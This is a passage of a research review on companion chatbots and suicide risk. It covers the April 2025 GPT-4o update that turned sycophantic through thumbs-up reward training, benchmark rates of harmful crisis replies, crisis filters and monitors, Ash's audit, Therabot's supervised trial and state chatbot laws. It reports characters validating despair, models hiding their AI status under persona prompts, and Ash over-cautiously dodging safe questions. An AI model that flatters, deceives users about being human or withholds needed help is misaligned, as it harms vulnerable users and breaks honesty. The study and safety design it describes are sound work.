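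No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT or Gemini caused any of these harms. In a different kind of case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

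If even some of the allegations are true, full post-training does not reliably protect people in danger. But lawsuits are a poor way to compare ChatGPT with a companion app. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in September 2025, so a failure that affected one user in a million each week would affect more than 800 people. A small companion app could have a failure rate a thousand times higher and produce no lawsuits.

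### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions on 27 April to soften the effect, and began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April.

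In an explanation published that May, OpenAI traced the fault to reward training. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful separately, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the model.

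The episode is unusually useful for separating causes because the product and its users stayed almost the same while the training changed. It is good evidence that changing a model's training can alter how an app responds to users within days. It is also evidence against the idea that more post-training makes a model safer, since additional post-training made this one worse. The mechanism resembles that of Chai's scorer, which learned from whether users wrote back.

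### General models with no app around them

Researchers can remove most of the product layer by sending messages straight to a model without a persona prompt. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five general models this way. Each model answered about 2,000 messages from 12 public collections of mental-health text, three times per message. GPT-4o mini then graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with experience of mental illness. The table gives the share of replies with the lowest grade.

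| Model | Messages about self-harm | Messages about suicidal thoughts | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 1.20% | 0.35% | 0.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.92% | 0.96% | 0.51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.88% | 1.14% | 0.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.80% | 2.19% | 0.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.51% | 6.40% | 2.79% |

The last column makes the models look safer than they were, because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. When a message did show a crisis, about 6.4% of Grok's replies were harmful, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5 nano's. Many of Grok's harmful replies opened with a caution and then gave the user what they had asked for.

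Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues call Grok "minimally aligned" and blame its makers' preference for directness over filtering. That is a reasonable guess, and it fits Grok's later result in MIRROR-Eval, where it did about as badly as Replika. But the researchers did not measure how much safety training any model had received, and the five models also differ in size, pretraining data and maker. The results more firmly support the conclusion that models sold as general assistants can differ more than tenfold in how often they harm people in crisis. The fact that a model was post-trained is therefore weak evidence about its safety unless we also know what the training rewarded.

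The grading has some weaknesses. GPT-4o mini came within one point of two expert raters on 84% of the replies they checked, while the experts came within one point of each other on 95%. It also graded its own replies, but it gave them the lowest average score of the five, so it does not seem to have favoured them.

Some failures came from misreading the user's message rather than from role-play or sycophancy. One user wrote that they had drafted their farewell letter and wanted a checklist of what else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o mini assumed the user was leaving a job and suggested handing over projects and returning company property. A friend who knew the user, or a companion app that remembered the previous week's conversations, might have recognized the possible suicide risk at once.

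A second fault is specific to cautious models. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model OLMo-2-32b, presumably in its post-trained version. Forty mental-health professionals and three trainees played fictional clients in conversations with the model. Each client made seven disclosures, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the order varied between clients. After every reply, the participant recorded whether the model had named the danger, shown empathy, suggested help and invited the client to keep talking about the problem.

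The model's replies nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. They became more likely to name the danger as the disclosures accumulated. But only 14% of the replies invited the client to say more, and these invitations became rarer. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% in reply to a first message and 0.8% in reply to a seventh.

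Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal and warn that a person who has just confided in the model could experience it as rejection. Because each turn added exactly one disclosure, they cannot separate the effect of rising danger from that of a longer conversation. Either way, a companion character tuned for engagement would probably do almost the reverse, inviting the user to continue every time and never mentioning a professional. A companion could beat a careful assistant on this one measure, which is a reason to score the elements of crisis handling separately.

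The same weights can also give very different results under different instructions. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models about 3,200 social-media posts, most of them disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, including inattention, stigma and inaccurate information. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, between 17.8% and 63.9% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model. Because a single fault was enough for a reply to be counted, these figures do not mean that up to 64% of the replies were dangerous.

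When the researchers added a response guide developed with clinicians, faults became significantly less common in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). With both the guide and a label describing the post's themes, the models' fault rates on the Reddit posts fell to between 1.9 and 3.3%. The label alone did not help. It made the models less likely to refuse, but four of the eight gave more faulty replies to the Reddit posts, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose fault rate rose from 55.5 to 71.8%.

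Changing the prompt reduced the rate of faulty replies by more than 50 percentage points in some models, about as much as the largest gaps between companion apps and assistants. This is the strongest reason to doubt that an app that behaves badly must have a bad model. But post-training had already taught the tested models to follow instructions. A base model might treat the prompt as text to continue, and a model tuned for a friendly voice might follow it less closely, as Çalık and Akkus's tuned models did with other instructions.

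### What happens when only the training changes

Controlled experiments provide strong evidence that tuning can weaken safety. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, character tuning cut refusals from 98% to 75%. In another, warmth training made otherwise identical models less accurate and more sycophantic. Both experiments compared a model with its own earlier version, so differences in filters, memory or users cannot explain the change. But neither measured how well the models handled crises.

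*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the right comparison. The researchers, based mainly at the MIT Media Lab, started from 18 reported cases of severe harm linked to chatbots. Of the six cases the paper describes in most detail, two involved ChatGPT, one a character on Meta's assistant, and three Character.AI or Chai. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn the 18 cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and to write the users' messages so that each crisis gradually worsened.

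Four models received the messages without a system prompt. One was Euryale, a version of Llama 3.3 that a hobbyist tuned for role-play and many people use as a companion. GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply made the user's situation better, worse or neither.

| Model | Replies that improved the situation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% |
| Euryale | 25.8% |

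In the suicide scenarios, Euryale made matters worse in 58.7% of its replies, while GPT-5 improved them in 91.9%. No model had a persona prompt or an app around it, so the difference must come mostly from the models. The results may favour GPT-5, because a model from the same family graded the replies and GPT-5 itself wrote the users' messages, but this would not explain why Euryale did so much worse than Gemma and Llama 4.

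Role-play tuning is a plausible cause, but the study cannot confirm it because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested Llama 4 rather than the Llama 3.3 model from which Euryale was made. The two other post-trained open models also gave worrying replies. When one user described putting their affairs in order, Gemma called it "a very practical thing to do" and praised the user's courage in sharing it. Llama 4 sometimes told people in acute distress only that it could not help.

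Users' age, sex and income explained very little of the variation in the study's results. Replies to elderly users had 23.5% lower odds of helping than replies to other adults, and replies to users on low incomes had 29.4% higher odds than replies to the wealthy. Because real users differ in many other ways, the study rules out only the simple explanation that the gap comes from differences in age, sex and income.

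None of these crisis tests compared a base model with its own post-trained version, and neither did MIRROR-Eval or Brewster and colleagues' study. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the harm comes from leaving out post-training.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

Researchers could fill this gap with one open model in four versions. They would start with the base model and its maker's post-trained version, then train a copy of each on the same character conversations, with no safety examples:

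| | No character tuning | Character tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **No post-training** | Base | Lightly tuned |
| **Full post-training** | Post-trained | Role-play tuned |

If the same conversations are used for both copies, any difference between the lightly tuned and role-play-tuned versions would come from the earlier post-training. Each version would run with and without a persona prompt, and with and without a safety filter, which makes 16 combinations. Without a persona prompt, the base model would continue a plain transcript with two neutrally labelled speakers.

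The researchers would test all 16 with the same simulated users. Messages written in advance, like those in the MIT study, keep the comparison exact but stop making sense if the chatbot says something unexpected. A simulated user who responds to the chatbot is more realistic, but the conversations then diverge. The researchers could use prewritten messages for the main comparison and repeat part of it with simulated users who respond.

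Clinicians would score the transcripts without knowing which combination had produced them. They would record each element of crisis handling separately, along with any encouragement of suicide or practical help with it. The blinding would be imperfect because a base model's rambling or a filter's helpline banner would reveal where some transcripts came from.

The most informative result would be how much of post-training's protection survives character tuning. If H is the share of conversations containing serious harm, the loss is

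D = (H_base − H_post-trained) − (H_lightly tuned − H_role-play tuned)

Suppose the four rates, in the order of the formula, were 40, 10, 45 and 30%. Post-training would lower the harm rate by 30 percentage points in the untuned models but only 15 in the tuned ones, so D would be 15 and character tuning would have removed half of the protection. If D were near zero and the persona prompt had a large effect, that would suggest the gap comes from the prompt instead.

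The experiment would be large but feasible. Sixty conversations for each combination would make 960, as many as in MIRROR-Eval. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points for the overall effect of post-training and about 13 for D, which compares smaller groups, so detecting a D of 10 would take more conversations.

Olmo 3 would be a good choice because its full training recipe is public. That would let researchers also build a fifth version, post-trained on everything except the safety prompts, to find out whether the protection comes from those prompts or, more generally, from learning to be an assistant. A sixth version, rewarded whenever the simulated user writes back, would test the effect of engagement goals separately from the other features of finished apps.

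## Safeguards developers can add back

A developer can keep a human-sounding model and still restore some of the protection post-training provides. Filters can catch many explicit signs of danger, and training on expert examples can teach a model how to respond to them. But most published results come from the groups that built the safeguards, and in the best clinical trial, staff read the conversations as they happened. Zhao and colleagues' method for limiting the damage from role-play tuning also restores many refusals, but they did not test it on crises.

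### Filters on what the user writes

A crisis filter doesn't change the character's voice until it detects danger, and it is probably the quickest way to set up the crisis protocol that some laws now require.

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter made by the health company Verily, where eight of the nine authors worked and held equity. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions. It first checks whether a message signals a crisis, then sorts crises into types, such as suicide, psychosis or abuse.

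A filter's sensitivity is the share of real crises that it catches, and its specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly does not flag. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, the Verily filter had a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. It missed nine crises and raised seven false alarms. On 794 messages about mental health from a dataset published by Nvidia, its sensitivity was 0.982 but its specificity fell to 0.859. The table compares the Verily filter with two general-purpose filters.

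| Filter | Verily set: crises caught | Verily set: false alarms | Nvidia set: crises caught | Nvidia set: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| Nvidia | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

The first set was probably too easy. Language models wrote its messages, 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger directly, and the harmless ones covered topics like appointments, insurance and lab results. Companion users also send song lyrics, dark jokes, break-up stories and role-play, which are much harder to tell apart from a crisis.

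Even the better figures lead to many false alarms when crises are rare. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of messages that signal a crisis, then

share of alarms that are real = s·p / [s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

Suppose one message in 1,000 signals a crisis. Of 100,000 messages, 100 would signal a crisis, and the filter would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 0.8% of the other 99,900, or about 799. Only 99 of the 898 alarms would be real, or about 11 in 100. With the figures from the Nvidia set, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Nelson and colleagues made a similar calculation and concluded that people would have to check the alarms.

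False alarms are more likely in long conversations. A typical Chai session has about 150 messages. If the user writes half of them and the filter's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for a user in no danger is 1 − 0.992^75, or about 45%. One unneeded helpline banner does little harm, but a user who sees one in nearly half of sessions may learn to ignore it. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more crises. OpenAI's filter raised only one false alarm on the Verily set but missed 523 of the 900 crises.

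The Verily test also used single messages, so it could not show whether the filter detects danger that emerges gradually. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that judges whole conversations. In a first validation, it accurately detected even subtle signs of self-harm, but it still needs testing on larger sets of real conversations.

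### Filters on what the character replies

A filter that reads only the user's messages cannot stop a character from answering an ordinary message with something manipulative. In October 2026, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, described a filter that reads the character's replies. (This is a different team from the one behind MIRROR-Eval.)

To collect examples of unsafe companion behavior, the researchers first had ten post-trained models play companions in 1,300 invented situations, while another model played the user and pushed the character towards a particular kind of harm. The 13 kinds included self-harm, hate speech and harms specific to relationships, such as control and manipulation. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the conversations. On average, 9.80% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, rising to 19.71% at three turns, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. Only 16%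 of the unsafe seven-turn conversations became unsafe in the character's first reply.

Ordinary users don't push this way, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The differences between models are more useful. All ten worked from the same character descriptions, yet the average share of unsafe conversations ranged from 3.80% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.18% for Qwen3-32B. A developer using Qwen3-32B could therefore make a large safety improvement by changing models, though the researchers did not measure which model made the more appealing companion.

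The researchers built the filter, called CompanionGuard, by tuning Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, on about 17,000 examples. They made two examples from each failed conversation. The one labeled "safe" stopped just before the exchange containing the first harmful reply, and the one labeled "unsafe" included that reply.

CompanionGuard classified 73.51% of 857 test examples correctly, compared with 46.67% for the original Llama Guard given the same list of harms. The improvement is large, but 528 of the examples were unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 61.6%. Judging from the published scores, CompanionGuard caught about 74% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe ones. False alarms would probably be rarer in normal use, because most of the safe test examples came from conversations that were about to become unsafe, which made them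 unusually hard to classify. False alarms would also do little harm if the app replaced the flagged reply before the user saw it.

The labels are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 supplied them, and its verdicts on whole conversations agreed closely with people's. But when it was given each conversation only up to the latest reply, along with the filter's general instructions, it matched the labels only 72% of the time. CompanionGuard also did worse on one collection of real companion conversations, where its F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms, was 59, compared with 77 on the simulated ones.

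Blocking a reply does not change the model that generated it, so the character may return to the subject in its next message, as one did in MIRROR-Eval.

### Choosing among a base model's replies

Kang and colleagues' pairing of a base model with a post-trained one, which they call a tandem model, follows a simple rule. The base model writes N candidate replies to the conversation c, and the post-trained model gives each candidate u a score s(u, c). The app sends the reply

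û = argmax s(u, c), for u in {u₁, …, u_N}

where argmax means the candidate with the highest score. The post-trained model may only choose, because rewriting a reply would bring back the assistant's manner.

Kang and colleagues found that messages chosen this way matched human ones almost as closely as the base models' unselected messages did. They also labelled the moves people make in booking conversations, such as requesting or giving information, and compared sequences of three moves. On a scale where 0 means identical to human conversation and 1 means completely different, the tandem scored 0.280, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 0.331, and its post-trained version scored 0.389.

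Kang and colleagues built the tandem to imitate users, so that developers could test chatbots without recruiting people. The choosing model picked the message that best fitted the conversation. They suggest that it could also filter out harmful content, but they did not test this in their main experiments. A companion developer would have to change the selection criterion from "most like what this person would write" to something closer to "best for the person reading it", and a stricter standard might make the replies less varied.

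Choosing also cannot help when every candidate is bad. If a share g of the base model's replies is good, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of N is good is

1 − (1 − g)^N

In the invented example of the user who writes late at night, about 6% of replies included a question about suicide. With eight candidates, the chance of getting at least one such reply is about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 49 candidates and make each message far more expensive. If the character has already spent an hour agreeing with the user's despair, the share of such replies might fall to 0.5%, and the chance of getting one among eight candidates would then be only about 4%.

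The rule always picks a candidate, even when the best one is harmful. A developer could set a minimum score and let the post-trained model write the reply when no candidate reaches it. The voice would then change, but only in conversations where the base model produced no safe reply. The model that chooses would also need clinical guidance, because chatbots tend to overrate warm replies to suicidal people.

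### Training a model for mental-health work

A developer can post-train a model for the conversations it will have instead of relying on a general assistant's training, as Slingshot AI did for its therapy app, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Slingshot pre-trained the model on anonymised psychotherapy data, then used supervised fine-tuning on expert-annotated material. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth.

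The researchers gave Ash and six general models 30 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. They ran each prompt 100 times, without any filter or hidden instructions, and used a language model to judge the answers. They then followed each answer with "This is for a presentation" to see whether an innocent excuse would make the answers less cautious.

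| Model | Harmful answers | After the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% | 68.7% |

The study's abstract reports a range of 18.0 to 52.0% for the general models, although its detailed results put DeepSeek at 17.2%. Ash did much better either way. But repeating 30 prompts 100 times shows how consistently a model answers those prompts and gives little evidence of how it would answer others. The excuse also raised Ash's rate of harmful answers about suicide and self-harm from 0.4% to 10.0%, about the same as Gemini's 10.5%. Every model scored close to 100% on two other tests, which used plainly dangerous requests and attempts to trick the model over several messages. None of the general models had instructions for therapy,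 and a developer who added some might narrow the gap.

Ash's caution extended to questions that are safe to answer. When a user asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74 to 100% for the other models. It almost never gave basic statistics about suicide. It did better with users who said they were having suicidal thoughts themselves, offering direct advice 93% of the time, compared with 60 to 80% for the others. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's indirect answers could reflect good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance. Answering a question with another question suits a therapist, but someone looking for help needs the information. The habit would also seem odd in a friend, though the study did not measure how human Ash sounds.

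### What the audit of Ash could see

The same study examined 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. In the finished app, a separate filter scans users' messages and shows a banner with crisis resources, and the model can also offer them in its replies. To check both safeguards, the researchers had a language model screen the conversations for suicide and self-harm risk. It flagged 800, and the filter had caught 456 of them. Psychologists read the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

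Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but the 800 include conversations that the filter had caught and others in which the psychologists found no risk. Ash failed in about 4% of the 80 confirmed cases that reached the model without a banner. The filter missed 80 of 536 known cases, or 15%, even if all 456 of its detections were correct. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the filter did not flag the messages, but the model decoded them and offered help. A developer who puts a filter around a model with no crisis training would have nothing to catch the cases the filter misses.

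Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without seeing the automatic verdicts, to look for risks that the screening had missed. Six contained a risk, and Ash had offered resources in all six. The researchers conclude, with 95% confidence, that the two layers fail in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But most conversations contain no risk, so this failure rate would be low even for a poor system. With only six cases, the results cannot rule out that Ash fails in nearly half of the conversations that do contain a risk.

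The audit covered only suicide and self-harm, not delusions, mania or eating disorders, and only users who had agreed to share their data. It checked whether resources appeared, which is a low standard for crisis handling, and could not show what happened to users afterwards. In *Chatbot Safety*, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, finds the results reassuring but calls the number of missed cases a lower bound. He adds that there is little evidence that showing people a helpline works. In the one study of uptake he cites, about a third of users said they would follow the suggestion, but nobody checked how many did.

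No independent test of Ash appears to be public, and the transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit. Outside tests of similar apps have found serious problems. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (May 2026), an assessment done with help from Stanford psychiatrists, rated the consumer version of Wysa an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Wysa, which has more than six million users, responded enthusiastically to signs of psychosis and mania, and it let a test user leave its suicide procedure after a single denial. Wysa's chief executive replied that the free app is a self-help tool for adults and that the version for schools has different controls, according to Hoodline's *Seattle Parents Sound Alarm as Teen Therapy Bots Go Off the Rails* (2026).

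*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a pilot study, rated the crisis features of commercial apps. Wysa scored highest, with 40.3 points out of 65 against an average of 24.9, but no app was rated "good". An app can evidently have more crisis features than its rivals and still handle a conversation badly.

### People who supervise the model

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, has the strongest evidence of benefit and was also the most closely supervised. Its developers had to start again more than once. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), their first chatbot wrote as if it were suicidal, and a second kept blaming users' problems on their parents.

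The trial version ran on two open models, Falcon and Llama 2. Nick Jacobson, who leads the project, told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that his team fine-tuned the models on expert material because this produced evidence-based replies more reliably than prompting a general model to act as a therapist. More than 100 people had spent about 100,000 hours on the project. Jacobson did not say whether the team started from the base or the post-trained versions, but this amount of work goes far beyond light tuning.

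The trial, published in March 2025, enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. It randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. The waiting-list group improved significantly less. Because people on a waiting list receive no attention, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's particular methods.

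The training does not seem to have made Therabot cold. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues found in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that participants' bond with it was about as strong as patients usually report with a human therapist. Participants rated its similarity to a real therapist 4.90 on a scale of one to seven. Yet the developers had trained it not to return affection, so if a user says "I love you", it asks what makes them feel that way. People can apparently become attached to a chatbot that does not claim to love them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a companion app more honest.

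When a user seems to be in danger, Therabot keeps talking with them. Jacobson reasoned that some people will confide in a chatbot but refuse any other help, so ending the chat would take away their only support. Meanwhile, separate models classify the risk, a red button starts to flash, and the app directs the user to emergency and crisis lines. The system also pages staff, who can contact the user directly.

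During the trial, staff monitored every message to and from Therabot in near real time rather than waiting for these alarms. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages participants sent. That is a low rate for models of that age, but the trial tested Therabot and its supervisors together, so it cannot show what would have happened to those users without the staff.

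Michael Heinz, first author of the Therabot trial, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health." In July 2026, Therabot was still in beta testing, and further trials were under way or in preparation. Jacobson expects those trials to rely more on automatic risk detection, since nobody can read every message once an app has many users.

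Two services for American schools already combine software with staff on a larger scale. In Sonar, which serves more than 25,000 young people, a model suggests replies and a human coach sends every message. This is like the tandem design, except that a person chooses the reply and can also rewrite it. In Alongside, students talk to a chatbot, which alerts school staff when it detects danger. When Common Sense Media simulated crises on both services, someone called the test user's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

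Both arrangements can fail. Coaches who see good suggestions all day may start to approve them without thinking. Alongside's software labelled at least one mention of suicidal thoughts as no risk, and a counsellor who relied on that label could have missed it.

Either arrangement would be hard for a companion app to copy. Suppose an app has 100,000 users a day who each write 75 messages, and it uses the Verily filter at its best measured accuracy. If one message in 1,000 signals a crisis, the filter would raise about 67,000 alarms a day. Spending one minute on each would take 140 people working eight-hour shifts, and most of the messages they read would be private ones from users in no danger. Students using Alongside know that the app may alert a school counsellor. But many people choose a companion because they believe nobody else is listening, and some would say less if they knew staff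 might read their messages.

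## What the law requires

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 states in June, before Hawaii's governor signed its bill. The total will probably grow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

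None of these laws appears to require a fully post-trained model. They put duties on whoever offers the chatbot, and a developer can meet most of those duties with a notice or a safety filter, whichever model generates the replies. A few newer rules limit what the character itself may say, and those would be much harder for a developer to meet with a lightly tuned open model.

### Who has to comply

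California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers any system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes customer-service bots, simple smart speakers, and video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. An operator is anyone who makes a companion platform available to a user in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this definition extends well beyond the companies that develop chatbots.

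According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26*, Hawaii defines an AI companion by its purpose, as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". New York's definition is also based on simulating a relationship. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product was not designed to do this, but California's test depends only on whether the product can do so. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language that covers any bot simulating human conversation.

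A developer who downloads an open model, tunes it on romantic dialogue and puts it online is an operator under SB 243, even with only a few hundred users. The company that released the model is an operator only if it also offers a companion chatbot. Oregon's definition is similar. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* notes that it covers anyone who "controls or makes available" the system, including a business that licensed it from someone else. A bill introduced in the Kentucky Legislature would instead cover only companion platforms with more than ten million registered users. The four small platforms whose founders spoke to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism would all fall far below that threshold.

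The Governor of California (2025) describes another Californian law as preventing those who "develop, alter, or use" AI from escaping liability by saying that the technology acted autonomously. Retuning a model would almost certainly count as altering it.

### Crisis protocols

All 12 laws require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. New York requires "reasonable efforts" to do this (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). A filter that scans users' messages and shows a helpline banner would probably be enough.

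California law goes further, requiring operators to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and to publish the details on their websites. A filter that checks only the user's messages would not fully meet this requirement.

The wording of California's law could also discourage good crisis handling. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made and what they do to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Crisis guidelines recommend asking directly whether a person is thinking about suicide, and a cautious developer could read the statute as a reason to block that question. The more sensible reading is that legislators wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it, but the act does not define which responses it covers. The number of referrals is also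 hard to interpret, since a high figure could reflect many users in danger, a sensitive filter or many false alarms.

None of the three laws in force appears to set a minimum accuracy for detection. Oregon's law comes closest to a clinical standard, requiring operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot responds when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Tobey and colleagues name Hawaii as the only other state whose law refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but SB 243 contains the same requirement.

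A small developer can afford this kind of compliance, because open filters exist and a banner costs almost nothing. These duties mostly don't cover the rest of crisis handling, such as listening well or not agreeing with a user who claims to be a burden.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

New York requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours. The rule covers adults and has applied since 5 November 2025. Gausen and colleagues argue against this kind of regular reminder.

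California and Hawaii require a notice that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The developer of an app that plainly advertises AI characters could argue that no reasonable person would be misled, but California's SB 243 separately requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

An on-screen notice satisfies the law in all three states even if the chatbot's character claims to be a person. Washington's law, due to take effect in 2027, goes further by requiring providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly representing itself as human to any user. Persona prompts suppressed disclosure of AI status in most of the post-trained models tested for it, and models tuned for a friendly voice have learned to avoid disclosing it. To comply, a developer using such a model would have to retrain it, rewrite the persona prompt or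 filter every reply.

### Children

Ten of the 12 laws, all but those of New York and Rhode Island, give minors extra protection. In most of these states, the duties begin once a provider knows, or has grounds to believe, that a user is under 18. Providers in Colorado and Georgia must also make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it. A further bill, which would ban unsafe companion features for minors, had reached its third reading in the New York State Senate by August 2026.

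Connecticut's law comes closest to regulating the model itself. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Under the other laws, a company can point to the reasonable measures it took, but Connecticut's test is what the finished chatbot could do. Evidence that tuning had removed a model's refusals would therefore count directly against the developer.

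California has the most detailed rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to determine users' ages, partly from signals that phones and app stores provide, or else to treat everyone as a child. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must by default:

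- turn off memory that carries over between conversations, with some leeway for users of 16 and 17;
- turn off push notifications;
- end a continuous session after one hour and stop all chatting after two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things with a child, many of which have appeared in tests of companion apps. They include claiming to be human or to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively, and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A keyword filter will not catch excessive flattery, so the developer needs a model trained not to flatter or a second model that judges each reply.

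The law also requires an operator that admits children to assess the risks to them, and document how it has reduced those risks, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A substantial modification is any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", which would often include switching or retuning the model. A company that tests dozens of models a day on its users, as Chai has done, would struggle to assess each model separately, but the law allows a single assessment for a comparable set of chatbots.

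When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California's law gives the operator a choice between notifying a linked parent, if that would not endanger the child, and giving the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. News coverage has made this duty sound stricter than it is. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

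Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for known minors. It deletes SB 243's duties toward them, and nothing in the text delays this. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but most of the replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. Between those dates, the three-hourly reminders and the ban on sexually explicit images for known minors would apparently lapse, while the crisis protocol for all users would continue.

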